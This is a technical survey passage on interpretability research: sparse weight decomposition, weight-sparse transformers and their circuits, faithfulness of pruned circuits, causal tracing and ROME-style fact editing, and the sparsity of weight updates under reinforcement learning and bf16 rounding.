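Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, a paper from August, split matrices without learning which parts each input needs. Their method, SWD, approximates a matrix W as the product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Their activation vectors h are rows, so each unit reads through a column of A and writes along a row of B. A unit is therefore also a rank-one part, but one that reads only a few coordinates and writes to only a few. SWD minimises the error on a sample of activations,

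average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries in A and B.

For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, SWD needed a few thousand tokens of text to reach an accuracy that trained methods reached with about a million. Yan and colleagues then selected the most important units for four tasks, such as choosing the right name or pronoun. SWD needed fewer nonzero weights than transcoders or a version of VPD to preserve the model's performance on these tasks. Results were similar for one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model about 400 times the size of the one Goodfire decomposed.

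The comparison is weak evidence about VPD as Goodfire used it. VPD with its original objective didn't reproduce the single matrix accurately enough, so the team used a version trained to match the matrix's output instead. Counting nonzero weights also favours SWD. In an exact singular value decomposition of the same GPT-2 matrix, nearly all of a unit's 3,840 entries are nonzero, so even a circuit of very few units looks large by this measure.

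When the team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, the errors added up and the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero entries to predict text lowered it to 3.44, about the same as for a model trained with sparse weights from the start. But that training can change how the model computes its answers, so the resulting units may no longer describe the original weights.

SWD also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the whole residual stream would turn sparse rows of B into dense ones, so SWD would have to find different units for what is in effect the same model. VPD's parts could rotate with the stream without changing any of VPD's five losses. Sparse connections with neurons don't have this problem.

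SWD does not require a unit to have one job. Yan and colleagues looked at six highly ranked units from a task about comparing numbers and found that four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. The other two seemed to respond to syntax and to names. They based these labels on the 20 strongest activations in only 2,048 tokens of text, and they warn against assuming that every unit has a single meaning.

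## What changes when a model is trained with most weights at zero?

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which only a small share of the weights are nonzero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. Parameter decomposition, by contrast, looks for simpler parts inside a model that has already been trained and in which almost every weight is nonzero.

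### Keeping only the largest weights

Most of the models have 8 layers and a residual stream of width 2,048, and all were trained on Python code. After each AdamW update, the training procedure keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in every matrix, including the embedding, and sets the rest to zero. The fraction kept is the same for every matrix, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

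A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. Training begins with all weights allowed to be nonzero, and the number allowed usually falls steadily over the first half of the run. The procedure leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights, because a neuron with fewer might stop working. It also limits activations, though less strictly, by letting only the largest quarter be nonzero wherever a layer takes input, computes or produces output.

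One component, a table, stays dense. It adjusts the next token's scores according to the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common token pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. The team counts only 0.9 million nonzero weights in some of the models, so its count evidently excludes the table.

Spreading a concept over many coordinates uses up more of a sparse model's limited nonzero weights. In the four-coordinate example, a neuron needed one nonzero weight to read or write the city feature when it lay on a single coordinate, and four when it was spread over all of them. With one neuron writing the feature and ten reading it, the first arrangement takes 11 weights and the second takes 44. An ordinary model has all 44 available either way, but a sparse model could use the other 33 for something else that lowers its loss.

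The rotation argument also fails for these models. Rotating the residual stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, breaking the training constraint, so the coordinates are a privileged basis regardless of the optimiser. Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the stream rose when they made the weights sparser, as one would expect if features were moving onto single coordinates.

### Circuits for 20 Python tasks

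The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must continue with ".add" if a variable was defined earlier as a set, or "+=" if it was defined as a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token. A node in these circuits is a neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or one coordinate that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search learns an on-off switch for every node, and a node that is off is fixed at its average activation at all positions.

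At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full sparse model made the model much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Some of that factor of 16 comes from counting edges, which makes dense circuits look large, as in the comparison between SWD and VPD. Ten neurons that read ten coordinates have 100 edges in a dense model but might have only ten in a sparse one. Comparing node counts would be fairer, and a replication discussed below did this.

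Sparser models of the same total size had smaller circuits but predicted code worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both measures. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

### How the model closes a string

The string-closing circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, is small enough to describe completely. The model's tokenizer joins each quotation mark to a bracket, so the input contains either `("` or `('`, and the model must later predict either `")` or `')`.

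The first step happens in the first MLP layer, numbered 0, where neuron 863 detects double quotes by reading coordinate 207 and neuron 2790 detects single quotes by reading coordinate 205. Both neurons write to coordinates 985 and 460. Coordinate 985 becomes positive after either kind of quote, so it marks where a string opened. Coordinate 460 becomes positive after a double quote and negative after a single quote, so its sign indicates the type of quote.

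In attention layer 10, one entry of head 82's key reads coordinate 985, and one entry of its value reads coordinate 460. The query entry that multiplies this key entry is positive and nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening quote whatever the current token is. The head copies the quote type from there to coordinate 83 at the current position, where it determines the closing quote.

| Coordinate | Written by | What it carries |
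|---|---|---|
| 205 | embedding | the signal for a single quote |
| 207 | embedding | the signal for a double quote |
| 985 | MLP layer 0 | a string opens here |
| 460 | MLP layer 0 | the type of quote that opened it |
| 83 | attention layer 10 | the type of string at the current position |

Of the nine edges, two go into the neurons, four come out of them, and the key, the value and the head's output have one each. The query needs no edge because a constant is enough. The 12 nodes are the two neurons, the three attention entries and the coordinates. Coordinates 985 and 460 are counted twice because one layer writes them and another reads them.

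Gao and colleagues also looked at coordinate 83 across ordinary training text. The attention layer's output there was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this example for its clarity and say that other nodes are less clean. Fixing the query at a constant over all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, while removing the output it controls raised it by 0.000147. The constant query is therefore a good approximation for this task but leaves out something the head does on other text.

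The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value entry have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 presumably serve other tasks, and 41 is few enough for a person to check.

### A concept on three coordinates

In the circuit for closing nested lists, the embedding of an opening bracket writes to three coordinates, 759, 826 and 1711. A head in layer 2 adds these, averages the sum over all the tokens so far and writes the average to coordinate 1249, which serves as a measure of nesting depth. In layer 4, another head turns that measure into a yes-or-no signal on coordinate 1079 for whether the list is nested and needs two closing brackets. So even in a sparse model, one concept can occupy three coordinates, while another depends on how large a single coordinate is.

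Understanding the circuit let the team predict two mistakes. The circuit computes nesting depth from an average that falls as the text grows, so the full model should treat a very long nested list as flat. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the model treat that list as nested. Both predictions were correct. Dense models of similar ability also made the first mistake. They may compute depth from a similar average, or they may handle long lists badly for another reason.

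Some neurons still have two unrelated meanings. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduces a public viewer for one of the models and gives an example of a neuron that responds positively to the keyword "for" and negatively to the function "sorted".

### When pruning invents a circuit

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and repeated the comparison on three tasks, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks. On the third, distinguishing questions from statements, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The advantage of sparse models is therefore not just a result of counting edges.

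But the pruning could also find circuits for tasks the model doesn't perform. Drori invented a task in which the model should output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough to get this right with over 95% probability, compared with about 10 for predicting "he" or "she".

A similar problem occurred on real tasks. In one circuit for pronouns, the attention head attended equally to all tokens, though in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because it used only value entries that were close to zero on words other than the name. Another node was active on female names in the circuit and on male names in the full model.

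Drori also pruned a model 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first person. A model can do this by using the first name directly or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. The second method gives the wrong pronoun when both names have the same gender. On sentences like that, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it wasn't using the second method. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero.

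Normalisation explains some of the trouble. Suppose 50 nodes each push the correct answer up by 0.1, for a total of 5, and the final normalisation divides this by 10, leaving 0.5. If only five of them are kept, their total push is 0.5, but the residual stream may have shrunk so much that normalisation now divides by 1. The result is still 0.5, so five nodes appear to contribute as much as 50. When Drori kept the divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

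Drori set pruned nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero usually gives smaller circuits, but they may be less faithful. The objection is to the pruning, not to sparse training. It casts doubt on the average circuit sizes more than on the string-closing circuit, which Gao and colleagues also checked by hand with activation patching and on ordinary text.

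### Describing one weight at a time

One way to avoid pruning is to study a single weight on all kinds of text. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one nonzero weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They showed those places to a language model, which wrote a short Python function to predict when the weight matters. The function could use the current token and up to eight tokens on either side.

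To test a function f, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where f said it mattered. Let L be the loss of the intact model, ΔL the increase from removing the weight, and L_f the loss after this partial restoration. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L)/ΔL

They also restored the weight only where f predicted it would not matter. A good function has a recovery near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second. They counted a weight as interpretable if the first recovery was at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25. The function also had to select no more than half of all positions, since one that selected nearly everything would pass the recovery test trivially. A function that picks half the positions at random would recover only about half the effect.

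One weight in layer 6 of OpenAI's model mattered only at the keywords "import" and "from", with recoveries of 100% and 0%. In the string-closing circuit, the weight from coordinate 207 to neuron 863 also got a nearly perfect score. Another weight in that circuit prevents the model from closing a string too early. No function of the current token alone could describe this weight, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. A function that also took eight earlier tokens as input passed.

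The language model wrote about 100 candidate functions for each weight, so the best one might have fitted its examples by chance. The researchers therefore tested that function on fresh text, and then on ten separate samples of it to see whether the score was stable. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose best function passed this stricter test.

| Model | Robustly interpretable weights |
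|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12 to 31%. The conference version gives 17 to 35% for the sparse models and 5 to 9% for the dense models, counting weights that passed a single check on fresh text. Requiring a stable result removes roughly half of the sparse models' weights from that count and most of the dense models'. The abstract's range appears to come from another count without this requirement.

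The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because both were trained on the same stories. Even so, part of the gap between them may come from the measurement. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes the loss so little that noise hides the effect, and a weight with no measurable effect can't pass the test. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to 30 points in a less strict version of the test, though it never changed the order of the four models.

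Describing when a weight matters can reveal structure that isn't visible in the neuron's activations, though it doesn't explain what the weight does. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights include separate weights for numbers of one, two and three digits.

### What carries over to ordinary models

The training rule keeps the same fraction of weights nonzero in every matrix, so we can't use these models to learn whether a sparse model would otherwise have more nonzero weights in the value matrices than in the query matrices, or more in late layers than in early ones. For example, an up matrix with four times as many entries as a query matrix always gets four times as many nonzero weights. A rule that kept the largest weights across the whole model would allow the fraction to vary between matrices, but it would need to correct for differences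 in their typical weight size.

Coordinate 83 carries the string type because the limit on nonzero weights favors putting a feature on a single coordinate. Ordinary training has no such limit, so the sparse models show only that a transformer can compute with features on single coordinates, not that ordinary transformers do.

Sparse and dense models behave alike in that tokens that are hard for one to predict are mostly hard for the other. Their losses on individual tokens correlate about as well as those of two dense models trained from different random initializations. But two models can make the same mistakes using different circuits, so this is only weak evidence that sparse and dense models share circuits.

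Training an ordinary-sized sparse model to find out takes too much compute, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save no time. In a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao called this a "terrible cost", accepted because zeros guarantee that interactions are sparse and free of interference weights. That guarantee covers only the removed connections, so a remaining weight can still interfere if its input coordinate carries two concepts.

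Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge. In announcing the work, Gao set the goal of completely understanding one model of perhaps GPT-3's ability, which is more modest than making frontier models interpretable.

### Bridges to a dense model

The team also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

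Training requires the translations to be accurate and the predictions of mixed models to match the dense model's. For example, a mixed model might run the dense model up to layer 2, translate its activations with the encoder, and run the remaining layers of the sparse model. Training applies the matching requirement in both directions and at every bridge, which pushes the two models towards performing the same computations at the same depth.

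One can then change a single coordinate in the sparse model and translate the change. If the coordinate has the value a in the current text and c in a text with the other kind of quote, the change to the dense model's activations is

change = α(c − a)b

where b is the decoder's vector for that coordinate and α sets the strength, from 0 to 1. A concept on one sparse coordinate thus becomes a direction that may involve every coordinate of the dense model.

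In a pair of four-layer models, changing the coordinate for quote type from double to single made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test changed a coordinate that marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to write the colon, but the effect was weaker.

These two results show that the bridges can find directions that matter to the dense model, but they provide much less evidence about its weights. Averaging the difference between texts with single and double quotes might have found a similar direction without any sparse model. The dense model could also compute the quote type in a completely different way from the sparse model before storing it along that direction.

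### Other kinds of sparsity

Later work has made existing models sparser instead of training a second model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a dense model further so that its attention heads move information between fewer pairs of tokens. In GPT-2, the remaining attention connections matched the strongest ones in the original better than chance, but only to a limited extent. The extra training reorganised the computation as well as removing unimportant connections, so the sparser model is an imperfect guide to the original.

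In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept the weights dense and instead limited how many neurons could be active. Their main model, trained on children's stories, has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, and only 8 neurons per layer can be active at any token. In an automated test of neuron descriptions, where guessing scores 0.5, its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for those of a dense model with the same loss. Making the dense model equally wide raised its score only to 0.667, so most of the improvement came from the limit on active neurons.

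Limiting the number of active neurons seems to put features on single neurons with a smaller increase in loss than setting most weights to zero. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about as much as a 2.3-fold increase in width lowers it. But it doesn't align features with the coordinates of the residual stream, because a neuron can still write to all of them without a penalty.

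Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP layer to imitate a sparse one, whose neurons they could treat as the true features. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, and the mixture was visible in its weight vectors. This is unusually direct evidence of superposition in a model of real text, but a dense layer trained on text from the start might mix its features differently from one trained to copy a sparse layer.

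## Does a feature's location tell us where to edit the model?

Bushnaq and colleagues checked one part of their decomposed model by rewriting it and looking at how the model then completed emoticons. Researchers who edit facts have relied on the same link between location and editing, first looking for the weights that hold a fact and then changing those weights. Experiments since 2023 have found that locating a fact gives little help with editing it.

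### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which became the standard way to locate a fact. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, researchers process the prompt normally and save every activation.
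2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third measures how much that activation matters. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token of the subject ("Needle" here) recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

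Meng and colleagues then repeated the test while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer helped, so the earlier benefit had depended on the MLP layers above. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. This matched the earlier view of MLP layers as key-value memories.

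### A rank-one edit

To test their conclusion, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the down matrix W of one middle MLP layer. It needs two vectors. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over several short texts that end with the subject. The value v is an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer. ROME finds v by optimisation, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

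W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text. Of all the matrices that map k to v, this one changes the outputs for those keys the least, as measured by total squared error.

Take a layer with two neurons and two outputs, the first promoting "Seattle" and the second "Paris". Let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so that both neurons promote "Seattle". The Space Needle has the key k = (1, 1), which gives Wk = (2, 0), and we want v = (0, 2) instead. Suppose ordinary text contains four keys of (1, 0) for every key of (0, 1), so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Then:

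- C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25
- Λ = (−2, 2)/1.25 = (−1.6, 1.6)
- W′ has the rows (0.6, −0.6) and (0.4, 1.6)

The edited matrix gives W′k = (0, 2), as intended. The common key (1, 0) used to give (1, 0) and now gives (0.6, 0.4), which still favours "Seattle". But the rare key (0, 1) now gives (−0.6, 1.6), so the edit has also changed another subject's output to "Paris". If we had ignored C and treated all directions alike, the new rows would have been (0, 0) and (1, 1), and every key would have given "Paris".

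This calculation doesn't require the layer to have held the old fact. The optimisation chooses v by its effect on the later layers, so it can search for a suitable vector at any layer whose output later layers still use.

GPT-2 XL gave the new answer for 99.8% of facts edited with ROME on a standard benchmark. Plain fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited sentence was no evidence that ROME had changed the right mechanism. The argument for ROME relied more on a harder test, in which edits had to carry over to paraphrases without affecting similar subjects.

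### Tracing hardly predicts where edits work

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each one at several layers. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but many of the facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The editing method ROME still worked on those facts. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

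At most layers, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was close to zero. At layer 6 it was −0.13, meaning that edits tended to be slightly less successful when the tracing effect was stronger. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Because these scores were so close to the maximum, tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance was therefore still unexplained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing itself. Even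 then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

One explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose layer 18 adds 3 to the score of "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 or layer 22 that raises the score of "Paris" by 10 would change the answer but leave the weights in layer 18 as they were. Hase and colleagues favour this explanation but find it surprising that information can enter at so many depths, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

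A model may also be able to store a fact in any of several layers. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. That would explain why edits work at many layers, and tracing would show only which layers the model happened to use. A fact could also have copies in several layers, in which case no single layer would be the right one to edit.

A third explanation is that tracing measures where information passes. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 also restores what earlier layers wrote to it, so a large effect shows only that the information was present by that layer.

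All three explanations would also weaken the common practice of editing a location to confirm that a feature is there. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this practice on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. Following earlier work, they used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and added a "truthful" direction to their outputs. This worked far better than editing 16 random heads, which looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

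The difference disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set. Random heads were then often as good as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the output matrices of all heads. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, 5 were enough, though none of them had high probe accuracy. The chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. This is one behaviour in one model, but it shows that even when a very small edit works well, edits in other locations may work too.

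### Choosing a layer today

Recent work suggests that the best layer to edit depends more on the model than on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts from five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. In most cases, the single layer that worked best on average was nearly as good as the best layer for each individual fact. For GPT-2 XL, the single layer scored 98.7% on one dataset, compared with 100% when the layer was chosen separately for each fact. On the hardest dataset, the scores were 82.6% and 89.0%, and the layer chosen by tracing scored 68.9%.

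They also propose a way to find this layer that takes less compute. For each layer, the method takes the dot product of two gradients, one for the old answer and one for the new, and sums it over a sample of facts. The layers it chose usually did better than those chosen by tracing. But on LLaMA2-7B the method of choosing hardly mattered, since random layers scored 95.8% and the selected layer 96.3%. In a separate comparison, tracing did better than random choice, so its average results are somewhat informative.

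A similar distinction between averages and single facts may explain why the newest results look mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. In one model, LLaDA, average tracing effects and average edit success rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers, where tracing effects had faded. Even a high correlation between these averages doesn't mean that tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it.

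Tracing may point to different layers for the same fact. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the Eiffel Tower's location was traced to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded. Some researchers still use tracing to decide which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, used it to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B.

A better reason to prefer MLP layers comes from *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which points out that an attention layer's output at one token mixes in information from other tokens. An edit to that output is therefore hard to confine to one subject, whereas an MLP layer takes input only from the current position.

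### What edits do to the rest of the model

Editing methods looked close to perfect for years, partly because the tests were easy. The usual test supplied the correct preceding tokens as the model generated each token of its answer, and stopped the model at the correct length. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) let edited models answer ordinary questions and stop on their own. Many models gave the right answer and then continued with repetitions or false statements.

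The table shows results for Llama-2-7b-chat. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers. MEND trains another network to propose the weight changes, while GRACE and WISE put new facts in added modules.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
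| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

ROME and MEMIT edits destroyed one another when applied in sequence, along with almost everything else the test measured. Fine-tuning kept about half of its new facts but damaged most unrelated answers. GRACE did not change unrelated answers, but the model hardly used the new facts.

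The worked example shows how such damage can build up. Each edit also changes the outputs for overlapping keys, including those of earlier edits. Yang and colleagues saw this when they made 100 MEMIT edits in five batches. The first batch worked well initially but lost much of its effect as they added later ones. The more recent AlphaEdit also has side effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a test on LLaMA3-8B in which AlphaEdit changed the most likely next token for 29% of queries it should have left alone, compared with about 23% for MEMIT.

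Long sequences of edits have become more manageable since then. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tested several kinds of editor over 10,000 edits. Editors that didn't account for earlier edits damaged the model's language understanding within a few hundred edits, as the size of the edited weights grew without limit. Some editors that used a penalty to account for past edits lasted for thousands, including a version of MEMIT that broke down at around 6,000. Methods designed to match the result of making all edits in a single batch remained stable through all 10,000. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that, with a suitable normalisation step, early edits can make later ones more reliable.

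Fine-tuning can also edit models well. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes its earlier poor results to flawed implementations. The paper's version trains only selected weights, chosen by testing edits at different positions without first locating the facts. It outperformed specialised editors and scaled to 100,000 edits and to models with 72 billion parameters, making it the most scalable of these methods.

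Editing facts that a model has to combine remains difficult. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) scored how much the components of GPT-2 Large mattered for answering 100 questions that require two facts. MLP layers 0 to 10 mattered, as ROME would predict, but so did MLP layers 17 to 22 and the attention and MLP layers near the end. An edit in the early layers may supply a new first fact in a form that these later layers don't use properly.

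### Which weights change in ordinary training

People who edit a model choose which weights to change, but ordinary training can change any of them. If a new skill were stored in one place, we might expect training to leave most other weights unchanged. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, it usually writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

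Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across the layers. In the two models they examined in detail, nearly all layers and matrices had similar shares of changed weights, with the normalisation gains as the main exception. The changes to each matrix also had nearly full rank, so they did not amount to a few read and write directions.

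They counted two weights as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001, which can hide real changes to very small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance that depends on the size of the weight and matches bfloat16 (bf16), the 16-bit number format in which most of these models store their weights. The table gives the share of weights that count as unchanged under this stricter test.

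| Model family | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.8% | 36.3–53.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.6% | 69.5–79.9% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 18.8% | 68.3% |

The gap between the two kinds of training is still large, but in the longest-trained small models most weights changed. The data may matter more than the type of training. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning left 91.2% of weights unchanged when it used correct answers the model had written itself. A preference-training method they class as reinforcement learning left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. These comparisons include public models trained with different settings, so learning rates may account for part of the difference.

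Zhu and colleagues also looked at where the changes fell inside each matrix. Five separately trained versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model shared more changed positions than expected by chance. In one middle layer, the overlap was 0.55 to 0.60 for every type of matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for random placement. The changes formed stripes along the rows of Q, K and V and the columns of O. In the layout used here, these stripes correspond to particular entries inside attention heads. There was no clear pattern along the other dimension, which corresponds to residual stream coordinates, in the Q and O matrices they tracked.

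Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning changes some layers more than others. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that most of the changes in 7-billion-parameter models were in the intermediate layers, while Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly across layers. Both counts of changes depend on how the weights are rounded, which depends on how large the weights are.

### Changes too small to see

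Neighbouring bf16 values near a number w are about |w|/128 apart, so a single change smaller than about |w|/256 is rounded away. For a weight of 0.0156, that threshold is about 0.000061. If each training step moves the weight by 0.000003, the stored value changes only after about 20 steps in the same direction. A weight of 0.0005 changes at the first step of that size. Training will therefore appear to change small weights more readily than large ones, even if it moves every weight by the same amount.

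Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored bf16 values stayed the same. Training normally keeps a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, where small changes can add up. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed at each step, compared with less than 1% of their bf16 versions.

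The learning rate has a similar effect. When Zhu and colleagues raised it, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that lower learning rates make direct bf16 updates sparser because rounding cancels more of them. Supervised fine-tuning can also look sparse for this reason. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites a study of small language models in which 77 to 98% of weights stored in bf16 never changed.

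Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only makes visible an existing bias in which weights training changes. They found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid changing the weights that contribute most to a matrix's leading singular directions. They then rotated or reordered the heads in some layers without changing what the model computed. In those layers only, the overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an unmodified run fell to chance. But reordering heads moves the same weights to new positions, so a comparison by position could miss the overlap even if training affected the same heads. The experiment shows that the location of the changes depends on the existing weights, but it does not show that a skill belongs in that location.

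The weight changes that rounding hides can have a large effect. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained a model on logic puzzles. With 32-bit weights, its accuracy on 64 puzzles rose from 17% to 84% after one step, while the version rounded to bf16 was still at 19% after three. Nearly all of the early improvement therefore depended on changes that a comparison of bf16 weights would have missed.

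### Is the skill in the weights that changed?

The changed weights must account for the difference in behaviour between the models before and after training, because nothing else differs, but the new skill itself may also use many weights that stayed the same. Suppose a model can already solve equations but usually guesses instead. Training could change a few weights so that it starts working through the steps, while all the weights that do the algebra stay the same.

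Mukherjee and colleagues offer stronger evidence that the changed weights matter. They retrained the original model, updating only those weights, and it performed as well as the fully trained model or better. With a method called PRIME, 90.5% of weights ended up the same in both models. However, about three quarters or more of the weights match simply because they kept their starting values in both. All weights matched within a tolerance of 0.0001, but at a learning rate of 0.000001 a weight needs roughly 100 steps in one direction to move that far. Training a random set of the same number of weights would show how much the choice of weights matters.

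Zhu and colleagues included a random set among their comparisons. The run that most closely followed normal training could change only small weights and those outside the leading singular directions, about 70% of the total. Training only the half of the weights most involved in the leading directions worked worst. This shows that some weights are easier to use for learning than others, but 70% of the model is too large a share to count as a location.

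A sparse pattern of changes is weak evidence that a skill is stored in the weights that changed, because much of the pattern reflects the number format, the learning rate and the size of the weights. The changes that remain visible are usually spread over the whole model. Some abilities may be stored more compactly. Datta and colleagues cite evidence that an unwanted ability, such as reciting memorised text, can depend on a small set of weights.
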